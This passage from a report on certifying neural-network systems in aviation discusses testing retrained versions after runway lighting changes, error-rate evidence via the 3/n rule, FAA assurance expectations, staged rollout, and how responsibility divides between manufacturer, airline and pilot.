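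The engineers might not notice the decline. If they replay a year of recorded approaches with the old lights, they can expect one or two errors from version 1 and two or three from version 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They learn more by running both versions on the same recordings and looking at every approach where the answers differ by more than a few metres. If there are 400 of these, people can examine them all. The comparison shows where the update has changed the answers, but it won't reveal errors that both versions share.

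Proving the performance with the new lights is even harder. By the 3/n rule, showing that the error rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach takes 150,000 approaches without an error. The fleet makes 15,000 approaches a year with the new lights, so this would take ten years. The manufacturer therefore has to combine fewer real approaches with simulation and an argument that nothing else about the runways has changed.

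The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version, and says that future methods should describe evidence that is sufficient and proportionate for a revision. Nobody has settled what that means for a retrained network. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a correction affects only a few functions. In a network, a small addition to the training data can change the output for any image, so an authority has good reason to ask for most of the original tests again. A manufacturer will reply that repeating them discourages it from fixing problems. Automated tests on a fixed set of recordings would reduce the work for both sides, provided the engineers keep adding new cases and don't train the network on the old ones.

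After approval, the airline could install version 2 on a few aircraft first and keep version 1 ready in case of trouble. For a while, pilots would move between aircraft with different versions and restrictions, so the display or the aircraft's documents would have to show which version is on board.

### Who does what

Manufacturers and airlines divide the work as usual in aviation, but an AI component makes each more dependent on the other's information.

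| Task | Manufacturer | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Defines the ODD and shows that the system works in it | Keeps its flights within the ODD and reports changes in its routes |
| Monitoring | Chooses the indicators and compares data from all customers | Records the data and passes on crews' reports |
| Restrictions | Decides when one is needed and informs the authority | Changes its procedures and tells its crews |
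| Updates | Retrains, tests and obtains approval | Installs the right version and trains its crews |

In the example, the airline would be at fault if it kept using the system on runways that the manufacturer had excluded. Fault is less clear for the period before the restriction. The FAA expects developers to consider the operating conditions that a product will meet throughout its life, so the manufacturer arguably should have foreseen new lights. The manufacturer could answer that the airline visited those airports every day and was the first to know about the lights. It would help to settle this before an accident, with a contract that requires the airline to report such changes.

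The FAA states that when a system takes over a task from a person, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. The European Cockpit Association wants ultimate responsibility to stay with human operators in every case. At Level 1 both positions can hold, because the designer answers for the quality of the advice and the pilot for the decision to follow it. At Level 3B no pilot takes part in the decision, so holding a pilot responsible for it would make little sense.
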